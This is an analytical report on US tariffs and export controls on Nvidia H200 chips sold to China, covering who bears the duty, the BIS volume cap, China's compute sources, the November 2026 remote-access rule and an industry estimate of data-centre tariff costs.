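Chinese companies that want H200s for training have few good substitutes. Chinese processors do not yet match the H200, prices on the unofficial market are much higher, and servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan there. A seller can therefore usually pass most of a duty on to these companies. For inference, companies can also use domestic chips or the RTX Pro 5500, so a 25 percent charge is more likely to make them buy something else.

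Beijing's approvals also make sales less responsive to price. A company permitted to import 10,000 H200s cannot import 20,000 if the price falls, so Nvidia gains no extra sales by absorbing the duty. If buyers value each chip at well over $33,750, Nvidia could add the duty to its price and sell the same number.

Nvidia held a large stock of H200s built for China, and by November it was shipping Vera Rubin, a platform two generations newer. A seller in that position may prefer to cut its price rather than be left with ageing chips. Nvidia probably had more bargaining power over chips it had not yet made, because it could use the manufacturing capacity for other products.

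### Nvidia's gross margin

Nvidia's accounts might offer another way to find out who paid. The company counts tariffs in its cost of revenue, so any duty it absorbed would reduce its gross margin. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter ending in October, down from 75.0 percent the quarter before.

The change of two-tenths of a point in Nvidia's margin could have had almost any cause, such as the launch costs of a new product. Even a larger change would not show who bore the duty. Suppose Nvidia owed $600 million of duty on its $2.4 billion of Chinese sales. If it absorbed the whole duty, its costs without the tariff would have been $600 million lower and its margin 75.3 percent. If it instead added the duty to its prices, both its revenue and its costs without the tariff would have been $600 million lower, and its margin 75.2 percent. The two cases differ by only about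 a tenth of a percentage point.

The actual duty may have been much smaller. If customs officers assessed it on a manufacturing value of a quarter of the sale price, it would have been $150 million, and its effect on the margin would be even harder to see.

Nvidia's margin is high enough that it could absorb the full 25 percent duty and still make a large profit on each chip. On a $27,000 sale with direct costs of a quarter of the price, Nvidia would keep $20,250 before the duty and $13,500 after paying $6,750. The high margin does not make Nvidia the likely payer, however, because whether it had to absorb the duty depends on the contract.

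### Delay and the unsold stock

Whoever owned the chips or had paid for them also bore the cost of the months of waiting. At 8 percent interest, a buyer who had paid $27,000 in advance would lose about $180 a month on each undelivered chip. If Nvidia still owned the chip and had spent $7,500 making it, the financing would cost about $50 a month. For 600,000 chips, the total would be $108 million a month if buyers had paid in advance and $30 million if Nvidia had not yet sold them.

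Buyers who planned products around chips that never arrived lose more than interest. They may have to pay unofficial prices, redesign their software for Chinese processors or postpone training. No public estimate of these losses exists, but they could easily exceed the duty for a company whose models fall behind.

Importers may also have owed a large tariff on the stock in Hong Kong. If all 600,000 chips went through an American laboratory, as the licensing policy requires, and the importers did not use a bond or another exemption, they would have owed about $1.1 billion at a manufacturing value of $7,500 a chip, or $4.05 billion at $27,000. They could not reclaim the duty, even if no customer in China ever received the chips.

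Once an importer has paid that duty, the duty no longer affects the lowest price worth accepting for the chip. A seller with a chip stranded in Hong Kong would do better to accept any price above what it could get elsewhere, even if that price did not cover the duty. The importers of the unsold chips therefore probably bore the duty at first, and would recover it only if buyers were later willing to pay enough.

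Nvidia does not appear to have written off a stock of this size by late October. Writing off 600,000 chips at $7,500 each would have cost $4.5 billion and cut its quarterly gross margin by almost four percentage points. The November halt makes a charge more likely, unless Nvidia can resell the chips in other countries, which might require a re-export licence.

### Evidence that would show who paid

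The most useful evidence would be a comparison between the contract price that licensed Chinese buyers paid and the price of the same board in a country where the chip tariff did not apply, such as Singapore, adjusted for freight and order size. If the Chinese price was higher by the full amount of the duty, the buyers bore the tariff. If the prices were the same, Nvidia or its partners bore it. If the gap was half the duty, the buyers and sellers split it.

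Customs records would show who imported the chips and at what value, but not who bore the tariff, because an importer can recover a duty by charging its customers more. Even an invoice that listed the tariff separately would not prove that the buyer bore it, since the seller could have lowered the chip's price to offset it.

The available evidence does not show how buyers and sellers divided the tariff on the H200s that reached customers. Neither the contract prices nor the customs entries appear to be public. Too few H200s had shipped before August for a useful comparison, and Nvidia then had only one quarter of substantial sales before it stopped shipping them.

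## The volume cap and China's supply of compute

Nvidia had sold China at most about 122,000 licensed H200s by late October 2026, but US rules allowed several times as many. Under the volume cap, China and Macau can receive at most half as many of a given chip as US customers have received. Think tanks estimate that the cap would permit about 800,000 to one million H200s, enough to add 40 to 50 percent to the AI compute China probably had at the end of 2025.

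### Units and aggregate TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule describes the cap in two ways. The preamble, which explains the rule but is not part of the regulations, compares the amount of "the product" going to China with the amount shipped for use in the United States. The regulation compares aggregate TPP, the sum of the processing performance of all the chips. It counts US shipments from when the chip first went to commercial customers until the date of the licence application.

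For a single model, both methods give the same answer. If US customers have received 100,000 H200s, half of their combined TPP is 791.6 million, which is the TPP of 50,000 H200s. The answers would differ if an exporter could use US sales of one model to justify exports of another. Nvidia could then export about 59,000 of the slower H200 NVL with the same 791.6 million TPP. The regulation probably rules this out, because it compares exports with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities" and identifies those commodities by technical figures, including TPP.

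The regulation is less clear about whose exports count. Nvidia and server makers may both apply for licences, but it doesn't specify whether an applicant has to include other companies' shipments to China. If each exporter counted only its own exports but everyone's US sales, their combined exports could exceed the cap.

An application that exceeds the cap faces a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review, but the government could still approve it. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, call the rule "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint" in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026).

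### How many H200s the cap allows

The calculation is short:

cap = ½ × chips sold worldwide × share used in the United States

Neither input is public. Most published estimates rely on Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that chip companies mostly do not disclose exact sales, so Epoch has to estimate them. Epoch estimates that 4.3 million H100s and H200s combined were sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

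*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, assumes that about half of these were H200s and that 75 percent of those went to US data centres. That gives a cap of about 787,500 H200s, or 12.5 billion TPP. CNAS assumes sales of two million H200s and a US share of 85 percent, which gives a cap of 850,000 chips, or 13.5 billion TPP.

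The two US shares differ because CNAS leaves China out. In early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI compute and countries other than the United States and China had 11.5 percent, so the US share outside China was about 85 percent. The share outside China is the better one to use for a chip that Nvidia could not legally sell to China at the time.

AMD's MI325X adds little to the total, as the Institute for Progress estimates that the cap would allow about 29,600 of them. CNAS's total for both chips is equivalent to about 890,000 H200s. The Institute gives one million as an upper limit, in case Epoch has missed some sales.

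The weakest assumption is that half of the 4.3 million chips were H200s. If 40 percent were H200s and 75 percent of those went to US customers, the cap would be 645,000 chips. If 60 percent were H200s and 85 percent of those went to US customers, it would be about 1.1 million.

In principle the cap grows by one chip for every two that Nvidia sells in the US, but US customers have switched to newer chips. Epoch recorded sales of 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 and only 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all 23,000 were H200s for American data centres, they would have raised the cap by 11,500.

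The total could be much higher if the government licensed every model that meets the January rule's technical limits, including H100s and older AMD chips. CNAS estimates that total at the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s, but it expects the government to approve only chips on which the government collects the 25 percent tariff.

The administration has also considered limiting how many chips each Chinese company can buy. PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco* cites a Bloomberg report that the proposed limit was 75,000, counting Nvidia and AMD chips together. Alibaba and ByteDance had each reportedly wanted about twice that many.

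Exports may already be close to the cap, even though few chips have reached the mainland, because H200s shipped to Hong Kong count towards it. Hong Kong reportedly has 600,000 chips, and Nvidia may have sold 122,000. If these are separate chips, the total is 722,000, or 92 percent of the Institute's central estimate of the cap. However, the two figures may overlap, and the Hong Kong count is uncertain.

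### Why the tariff sets no ceiling

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the effect of the sales depends mainly on how many chips are sold, and that several million H200-class chips would matter far more than a few hundred thousand. It cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would probably buy more than two million within a year without export restrictions.

A 25 percent tariff would not have brought sales down to the cap. Suppose that Chinese companies would buy two million H200s at $27,000 each, and that their purchases are inversely proportional to the price. If they bore the full duty and paid $33,750 per chip, they would still buy 1.6 million, about twice the cap of 787,500. If customs officers assessed the duty on a low manufacturing value, making it only 6.25 percent of the price, they would buy 1.88 million. Only a tariff of about 150 percent would cut purchases to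 the cap.

A tariff also gives the government a financial reason to allow more sales. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate of $6.5 billion in revenue from the charge. At $6,750 a chip, raising that much would require sales of about 960,000 chips. Doubling the revenue would require almost two million, which would exceed the cap.

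### What capped sales would add

Analysts usually measure a country's compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic at the same speed, even though its memory is faster.

CNAS compares the cap with what Chinese factories could make in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, while Bloomberg forecasts 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D. CNAS uses TPP to convert these forecasts to about 228,000 and 556,000 H200-equivalents. It takes the average, 390,000, so sales at the cap would add more than twice as much compute as China would produce itself.

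The Institute for Progress estimates that the cap is about four times Chinese production. Its figure for the cap is similar to the earlier estimate, so the multiples differ mainly because the estimates of Chinese production differ. One million H200s would be four times an output of 250,000, and that output is close to the SemiAnalysis forecast.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that exports of about 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent relative to a projected 2026 baseline. This implies a baseline of at most about 350,000 H200-equivalents, which is roughly what China could manufacture in a year and much less than it already owns. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents and describes this as roughly a third of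 China's total compute. The total would therefore be about two million, and 890,000 more would increase it by about 45 percent.

Other figures support an estimate of about two million H100-equivalents in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million, which would give China about 13 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch's data, puts China's share at 11 percent, measured by electrical power. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, credits China with a quarter of global capacity and the United States with 44 percent. ITIF was probably counting data centres of all kinds, since estimates based on AI chips put the US share at around 75 percent.

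On these estimates, the United States has about 11 million H100-equivalents to China's two million, a ratio of 5.6. Sales at the cap would reduce the ratio to 3.9 if nothing else changed, but both countries are adding compute quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the US stock tripled again in 2026 and China added only the 390,000 that CNAS expects it to make, the ratio would rise to about 14. With H200 sales at the cap as well, it would rise to about 10. The US lead would grow in either case. CNAS also expects it to grow if US compute keeps tripling each year and exports stay fixed. Sales of 122,000 chips would hardly affect the lead.

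Without a cap, H200 sales could greatly reduce the US lead in new compute. In an earlier analysis that counted only chips produced in 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China if there were no exports or smuggling. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because Blackwell chips, unlike the H200, run faster on 4-bit numbers, and because nobody knows how many H200s China would buy.

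The cap looks large when compared with the compute of single companies. CNAS wrote that capped exports would nearly equal all of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* has since put OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so the cap is closer to half of OpenAI's total. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2, a data centre run by Elon Musk's company xAI, had in March 2026. A limit of 75,000 or 100,000 chips per company would prevent that, but IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could still in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month.

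Exports can also narrow the gap by reducing US supply. The Institute for Progress bases its calculation on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. An H200 needs six stacks, and Nvidia's more powerful B200 needs eight of the same kind. If memory makers cannot increase output, each H200 built for China uses enough memory for three quarters of a B200. The United States then loses 3,375 trillion operations per second (0.75 × 4,500), which is 1.7 times the 1,979 that China gains.

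This is an upper estimate, and it applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia reportedly already had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Exporting those would reduce the supply for US customers only if one of them wanted the chips at the price offered to China, and the Institute found only weak public evidence of that. It thinks the 250,000 that Nvidia made in early 2026 probably did take capacity from US buyers.

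### Domestic, smuggled and rented compute

The licensed trade is only one of China's sources of compute.

| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed exports at the cap | About 800,000 to 1 million | Total allowed |
| Licensed H200 sales | At most 122,000 | To October 2026 |
| Chinese-made chips | About 228,000 to 556,000 | Forecast for 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Total through 2025 |
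| Rented from cloud companies | 670,000 to 9 million | In use in 2026 |

Huawei's 910C is China's best widely produced AI chip. It has a TPP of 12,032, about three quarters of the H200's, and two thirds of the H200's memory bandwidth, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a Reuters article. SemiAnalysis identifies the shortage of high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacle to making more 910Cs, and its forecast assumes Huawei uses all the memory it can get. CNAS warns that production could be much higher if China solves this problem.

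Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if it made more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes what it calls very aggressive assumptions, with Huawei producing two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. The combined computing power of Huawei's chips would still be about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving and its output is growing.

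Smuggling has probably brought in more compute than licensed H200 sales. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000, is more than five times the most that Nvidia can have sold under licence by October. Trade statistics show part of the flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was all AI servers costing $37,500 per chip, they would contain about 85,000 chips.

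Renting may be China's largest source of compute, but its amount is the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents held by the main US cloud companies and subtracts what American AI developers rent. This leaves up to nine million that Chinese companies could be using. The post's lower bound is 670,000. Cloud providers do not publish the actual number, and the post's author knew of no provider that reports it to the US government.

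Until November 2026, renting was generally legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company therefore needed no licence to use somebody else's chips in Malaysia.

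In May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell AI chips to companies headquartered in China, or to their subsidiaries, anywhere outside the United States. The requirement dates from 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy advanced processors. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes confusion about the requirement to the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025.

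### How the tariff and the test affect the alternatives

A charge on licensed chips makes the other sources relatively cheaper. Chips in a Malaysian data centre can come straight from Taiwan, so they owe no US tariff and need no laboratory test. The median listed price for renting an H200 was about $4 an hour at the end of 2025, according to the Institute for Progress. At that price, a duty of $6,750 would pay for about 1,690 hours, or ten weeks of continuous use. The duty could matter to a company that needs the chips for a few months, but much less to one that expects to use them for several years.

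The tariff also protects Huawei's prices. At $27,000, an H200 costs $1.71 per unit of TPP, and a 910C would match that at about $20,500. If the buyer pays the full duty on the H200, Huawei can charge about $25,600 and still match the H200's price per unit of TPP. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the 910C has slower memory and developers would have to adapt their software.

The tariff is unlikely to push many buyers towards smuggled chips, because H200s on the unofficial market cost about twice as much as licensed ones with the full duty included. Companies pay that much when they cannot get licensed chips, either because Beijing has not approved the import or because the United States would refuse the licence.

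The test adds little to the price, but the licence application requires a buyer to disclose its security arrangements and its cloud customers, including those in China. A company with military ties has a strong reason to avoid that scrutiny, whatever the tariff. Other companies could rent compute abroad without needing either government to approve a chip purchase, but that option is now much narrower.

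### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order.

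Its main provision covers data centres outside the United States. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting compute to these companies.

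Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million aggregate TPP. That is about 758 H200s or 333 B200s, and about a thousandth of the compute the volume cap allows. Operators must add together data centres that are networked to work as one, so they cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large cluster between buildings. The threshold is high enough for ordinary business use but too low for training the biggest models, which the Carnegie Endowment says takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

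The rule also covers chips that have already been exported. If a data centre later starts renting significant compute to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers or videos to social media users, because it does not consider them the same security threat. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) explains that the compute must be used only for that purpose and that companies must report it.

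A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. It would need a licence if it planned to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

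BIS also warned that it may act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. According to EconoTimes, Singapore said it was discussing the rule's scope with US officials, and Malaysia pointed to the permits it has required since July 2025 for exports and transshipments of advanced US chips.

Another change affects chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is based in a country to which exports require a licence. This could make it harder for Chinese designers to make up for limited factory capacity at home.

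The rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, because its controls apply to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. It also relies on what exporters and data centres know about their customers, although it requires them to investigate who owns and controls those customers. According to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), BIS has suspended until 10 January 2027 its "50% Affiliates Rule", which extends blacklist restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own.

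Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying the most advanced US chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule also makes the licensed H200 more valuable to Chinese companies. They can still apply to buy tens of thousands of H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but renting 800 of them in Singapore now also requires a licence.

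### How far compute limits Chinese developers

Chinese AI companies describe the chip shortage as their critical bottleneck, according to CNAS. By January 2026 they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, about as much compute as China owned in total. Those orders may be inflated, but prices on the unofficial market are stronger evidence of a shortage. Buyers there pay twice the licensed price, duty included, for an H200, which they would not do if they had enough compute.

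ITIF took the opposite view in December 2025, writing that China had a surplus of compute after a surge in data-centre construction and did not need H200s to compete with the United States. China could have both a surplus and a shortage if much of its unused capacity consists of chips too weak, or too scattered, to train large models. Beijing's decision to reserve H200s for training fits that explanation, although the stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that it did not see the shortage as urgent.

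A developer that is short of compute can still train a strong model, but it may run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, not for training or running its public models. It also argues that compute has compounding returns, because better products bring in revenue that pays for more chips and research. If so, even a temporary shortage could have lasting effects.

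None of this evidence measures how much faster Chinese AI would progress with more H200s. The estimates above cover chips and processing power, and no published study appears to have linked the 2026 deliveries to a particular model or an earlier release date.

### Faster progress or continued dependence

Opponents argue that the sales give away an advantage China could not easily get elsewhere. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire writes that US policy since 2022 had been to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and calls the decision to sell the H200 a significant change. IAPS also objects on military grounds, because compute sold to a civilian developer can help China's armed forces even if the developer never passes on the chips. Researchers have documented dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's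 models.

Supporters reply that the H200 is a good chip but no longer America's best, and that Chinese companies will buy chips from someone. If they buy from Nvidia, their engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei loses the revenue and the experience of serving demanding customers. On this view, export controls give China's chip industry a protected market.

This argument depends on whether H200s replace Huawei chips or add to China's total supply. For now they mostly add to it. The Institute for Progress says that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Chinese companies want, and memory supply limits how many more it can make. If Huawei can sell everything it produces, Nvidia's sales increase China's compute without costing Huawei many customers. Those sales could still lower the prices Huawei can charge, and Nvidia's chips would compete more directly with Huawei's once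 Huawei solves its memory problem.

Beijing can also prevent dependence by controlling imports. CNAS reports that in early 2026 Chinese customs told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while officials told companies to buy them only when "necessary" and discussed exceptions for research. Egan and Sanders think this uncertainty keeps demand for Huawei's chips growing and lets China cut off imports of US chips once it no longer needs them.

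The US measures make Chinese dependence on Nvidia less likely. A tariff raises the price of Nvidia's chips, and a cap based on US sales of an ageing chip leaves the company little room to increase its share of the Chinese market. Chinese companies also have to plan for the possibility that supplies will stop, as they did in November. To keep them dependent, the United States would have to offer large, reliable supplies of chips that stay ahead of Huawei's, and those sales would speed up Chinese AI the most.

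Evidence from 2026 more strongly supports the claim that H200s add to China's compute than the claim that they hold back its chip industry. But so few have been sold so far that they have probably had little effect on either.

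## The data centre exemption and the cost of ending it

The January tariff has so far cost American AI developers very little, because it applies only to H200-class chips and the data centre exemption covers even those if they go to a large AI facility. The cost would be much higher if the government ended the exemption and extended the tariff to newer chips and complete servers. One trade association estimates that cost at $180 billion a year. The estimate depends on several doubtful assumptions, but such a tariff would still make compute in the United States noticeably more expensive.

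### Which data centres qualify

Under the White House annex, a data centre qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of "new load" for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data production. If the rest of the server and the cooling raise the power needed per H200 from 700 watts to 1,400, 100 megawatts would power about 71,000 of the chips.

The annex does not define what counts as new. An operator that replaces the chips in an existing 150-megawatt building may add no load, and would have to rely on the separate exemption for repairs and replacements. It is also unclear whether a site built in stages of 40 megawatts counts as one facility, or whether tenants who share a building can combine their loads.

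The law firm White & Case notes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the customs instructions do not specify what evidence importers need to prove that they qualify. This is awkward for a distributor that imports servers before finding a buyer, because it cannot yet know how large the buyer's data centre will be.

### What smaller operators pay

An operator below the threshold can owe a large duty if no other exemption applies. On the same assumption about power, a 20-megawatt data centre would hold about 14,300 H200s. If each chip cost $30,000, the duty would be $107 million. A 95-megawatt facility would owe about $509 million, but a 105-megawatt one would owe nothing, so a developer planning a facility just below the threshold has a strong reason to build a larger one.

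Few operators are likely to pay these sums. Startups, public bodies and research projects have their own exemptions. Any operator can also avoid the tariff by buying a newer chip, such as Nvidia's B200, which is too powerful for the tariff's technical bands. The most exposed buyer is an established company, perhaps a bank or a mid-sized cloud provider, that wants H200s for routine work at a small site.

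### How much the exemption saves

In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, published by the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, Hsiao (2026) reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 and paid little or no tariff on them. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion, or nearly $72 billion a year.

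Hsiao credits the exemption for this, but most of these machines would probably have been duty-free anyway, because their chips fall outside the bands. Epoch AI counted 23,000 H100s and H200s sold in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s for American data centres, the duty would have been about $173 million a quarter, or $690 million a year, at a price of $30,000 a chip.

Ending the exemption without otherwise changing the tariff would therefore cost American AI developers less than 1% of the $72 billion. The large estimates also include the cost of extending the tariff to other chips and to servers, which the proclamation raises as a possible second phase.

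### The review due on 1 July

The proclamation required the commerce secretary to update the president by 1 July 2026 on the market for chips used in US data centres, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. On 27 August, The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* reported that the update had not appeared. No public version seems to have come out since.

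The exemption has no expiry date, and the president can change it without waiting for the update. The Next Web therefore overstates the review's legal role when it describes the review as determining whether the exemption continues. The proclamation does not require anyone to publish the update, so the secretary may have delivered it on time even if it is not public.

Officials have given mixed signals about the exemption's future. According to an August report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, the administration might scrap the data centre exemption. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would not pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). In late October, the trade association behind the $180 billion estimate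 still described the exemption as under review.

### CCIA's estimate

That association is the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. It published its first estimate in June as *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026). Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, starts with three numbers:

- Computing equipment accounts for 78 percent of data centre spending: 61 percent for servers, 10 percent for networking and 6.5 percent for storage, with rounding.
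- Imports make up 80 percent of that equipment. This is the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70 to 90 percent.
- The tariff rate is 25 percent, on both chips and servers.

Multiplied together, these give:

0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6 percent

This is the effective tax on building a data centre if buyers bear the whole duty. Wagener applies it to a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that US data centre spending will total $2.7 trillion from 2025 to 2030. To exclude 2025, he takes five sixths of that, or $2.25 trillion. The tariff would then cost $351 billion over five years, or about $70 billion a year, if companies built everything they had planned. The annual figure is close to a quarter of the annual imports implied by Hsiao's figure, so the estimate looks plausible.

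The next step is to estimate how much companies would not build. Wagener divides them into three groups.

| Group | Share of planned spending | Share lost | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies that fund themselves | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Developers that borrow, and specialised AI cloud companies | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Other companies and shared data centres | 10% | 20% | 2 points |

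The total is 20 percent of $2.25 trillion. That is $450 billion, or $90 billion a year. Wagener treats each dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost GDP, which makes the annual loss about 0.29 percent of GDP. He then applies Okun's law, a rule of thumb that a 1 percent fall in output raises unemployment by half a percentage point. In a labour force of 170 million, that puts 243,000 jobs at risk.

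In October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) doubled the estimate to $180 billion a year and raised the number of jobs to 474,000. The effective tax was still 15.6 percent, but CCIA had moved the window to 2027–2031 and used a larger spending forecast, with $900 billion now at risk. If the share lost is still 20 percent, the forecast must be about $4.5 trillion, twice the June figure. The estimate therefore doubled because companies plan to build more, not because CCIA found the tariff more harmful.

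### The elasticity CCIA assumes

A 15.6 percent rise in cost that removes 20 percent of investment implies an elasticity of about 1.3 (20 ÷ 15.6), meaning that companies build about 1.3 percent less for each 1 percent increase in cost. The elasticity is 0.6 for the large cloud companies and 2.6 for the developers that borrow.

CCIA supports the 40 percent loss among borrowers mainly by pointing to their finances. These borrowers typically expect a return of 11 to 19 percent a year on their own money, and CCIA argues that the tariff would use up roughly the whole margin on a typical deal. It does not derive this estimate or the other responses from past price changes.

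Suppose a $100 million project uses $70 million of borrowed money and $30 million from its owners, who receive about $6 million a year for ten years after loan payments. Their return is 15 percent. If the tariff adds $15.6 million, lenders refuse to lend more and rents stay the same, the owners have to put in $45.6 million for the same income, and their return drops to about 5 percent. Many owners would give up on the project. But rents might rise, since every developer in the country would face the same tariff. If customers paid about $3.1 million more a year, the owners' return would be back to 15 percent.

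CCIA's milder scenarios also raise doubts about its assumptions. The investment losses in the last two rows below follow from its GDP figures, since CCIA treats investment losses and GDP losses as equal.

| Policy | Effective tax | Investment lost | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | 8% | 1.7 |
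| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | 3.6% | 1.9 |

Each percentage point of tax removes more investment when the tax is small than when it is large. This is hard to reconcile with CCIA's argument that a large shock pushes borrowers past a critical threshold. If most projects can absorb some extra cost, a 1.9 percent tax should stop very few of them.

The cancellation rates matter more than the 80 percent import share, which The Next Web considers the most important assumption. There is also less evidence for the cancellation rates. Moving the import share across its full range, from 70 to 90 percent, changes the effective tax only from 13.7 to 17.6 percent. If every group cut back half as much, the annual loss would fall from $90 billion to $45 billion in the June version.

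### Investment, imports and GDP

Cancelling data centre investment reduces GDP by less than the amount cancelled, because GDP measures what a country produces and so excludes imports. On CCIA's figures, $100 of data centre spending includes $62.40 of imported equipment. If a company cancels it, investment falls by $100, but imports also fall by $62.40, so the direct loss to GDP is $37.60.

CCIA recognises this but makes two adjustments that bring the loss back to about $100. It first raises $37.60 to about $65 by adding the profit that US companies such as Nvidia earn from designing chips made abroad. It then multiplies by 1.7 to account for the business that data centres bring to suppliers and local shops. This gives about $110, which it rounds down.

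Nvidia would lose the design profit only if it could not sell the chips to someone else, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand still exceeds supply. The multiplier of 1.7 is reasonable if cancelled projects leave builders and electricians without work, but the knock-on losses are small if most of these workers move to other projects.

| How CCIA's GDP loss changes | June estimate, per year | October estimate, per year |
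|---|---|---|
| As published | $90 billion | $180 billion |
| Without the chip designers' profit | $58 billion | $115 billion |
| Without the profit or the multiplier | $34 billion | $68 billion |

The job figures would shrink in proportion, to about 91,000 and 178,000 in the last row. CCIA also leaves out that the government could spend the tariff revenue or use it to cut other taxes. The June model implies that this revenue would be about $56 billion a year if companies still built 80 percent of what they had planned.

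CCIA's June summary also overstates how much of the economy is at stake. It attributes 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025 to the data centre buildout, but that figure, from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, covers all information processing equipment and software.

### Delay and relocation

The $450 billion includes projects that companies would postpone beyond 2030 or move abroad. CCIA expects the large cloud companies and the smallest group only to delay or relocate projects, not cancel them. Those two groups account for $180 billion, or 40 percent of the total. A data centre that opens in January 2031 instead of December 2030 counts as a complete loss, even though it is only a month late.

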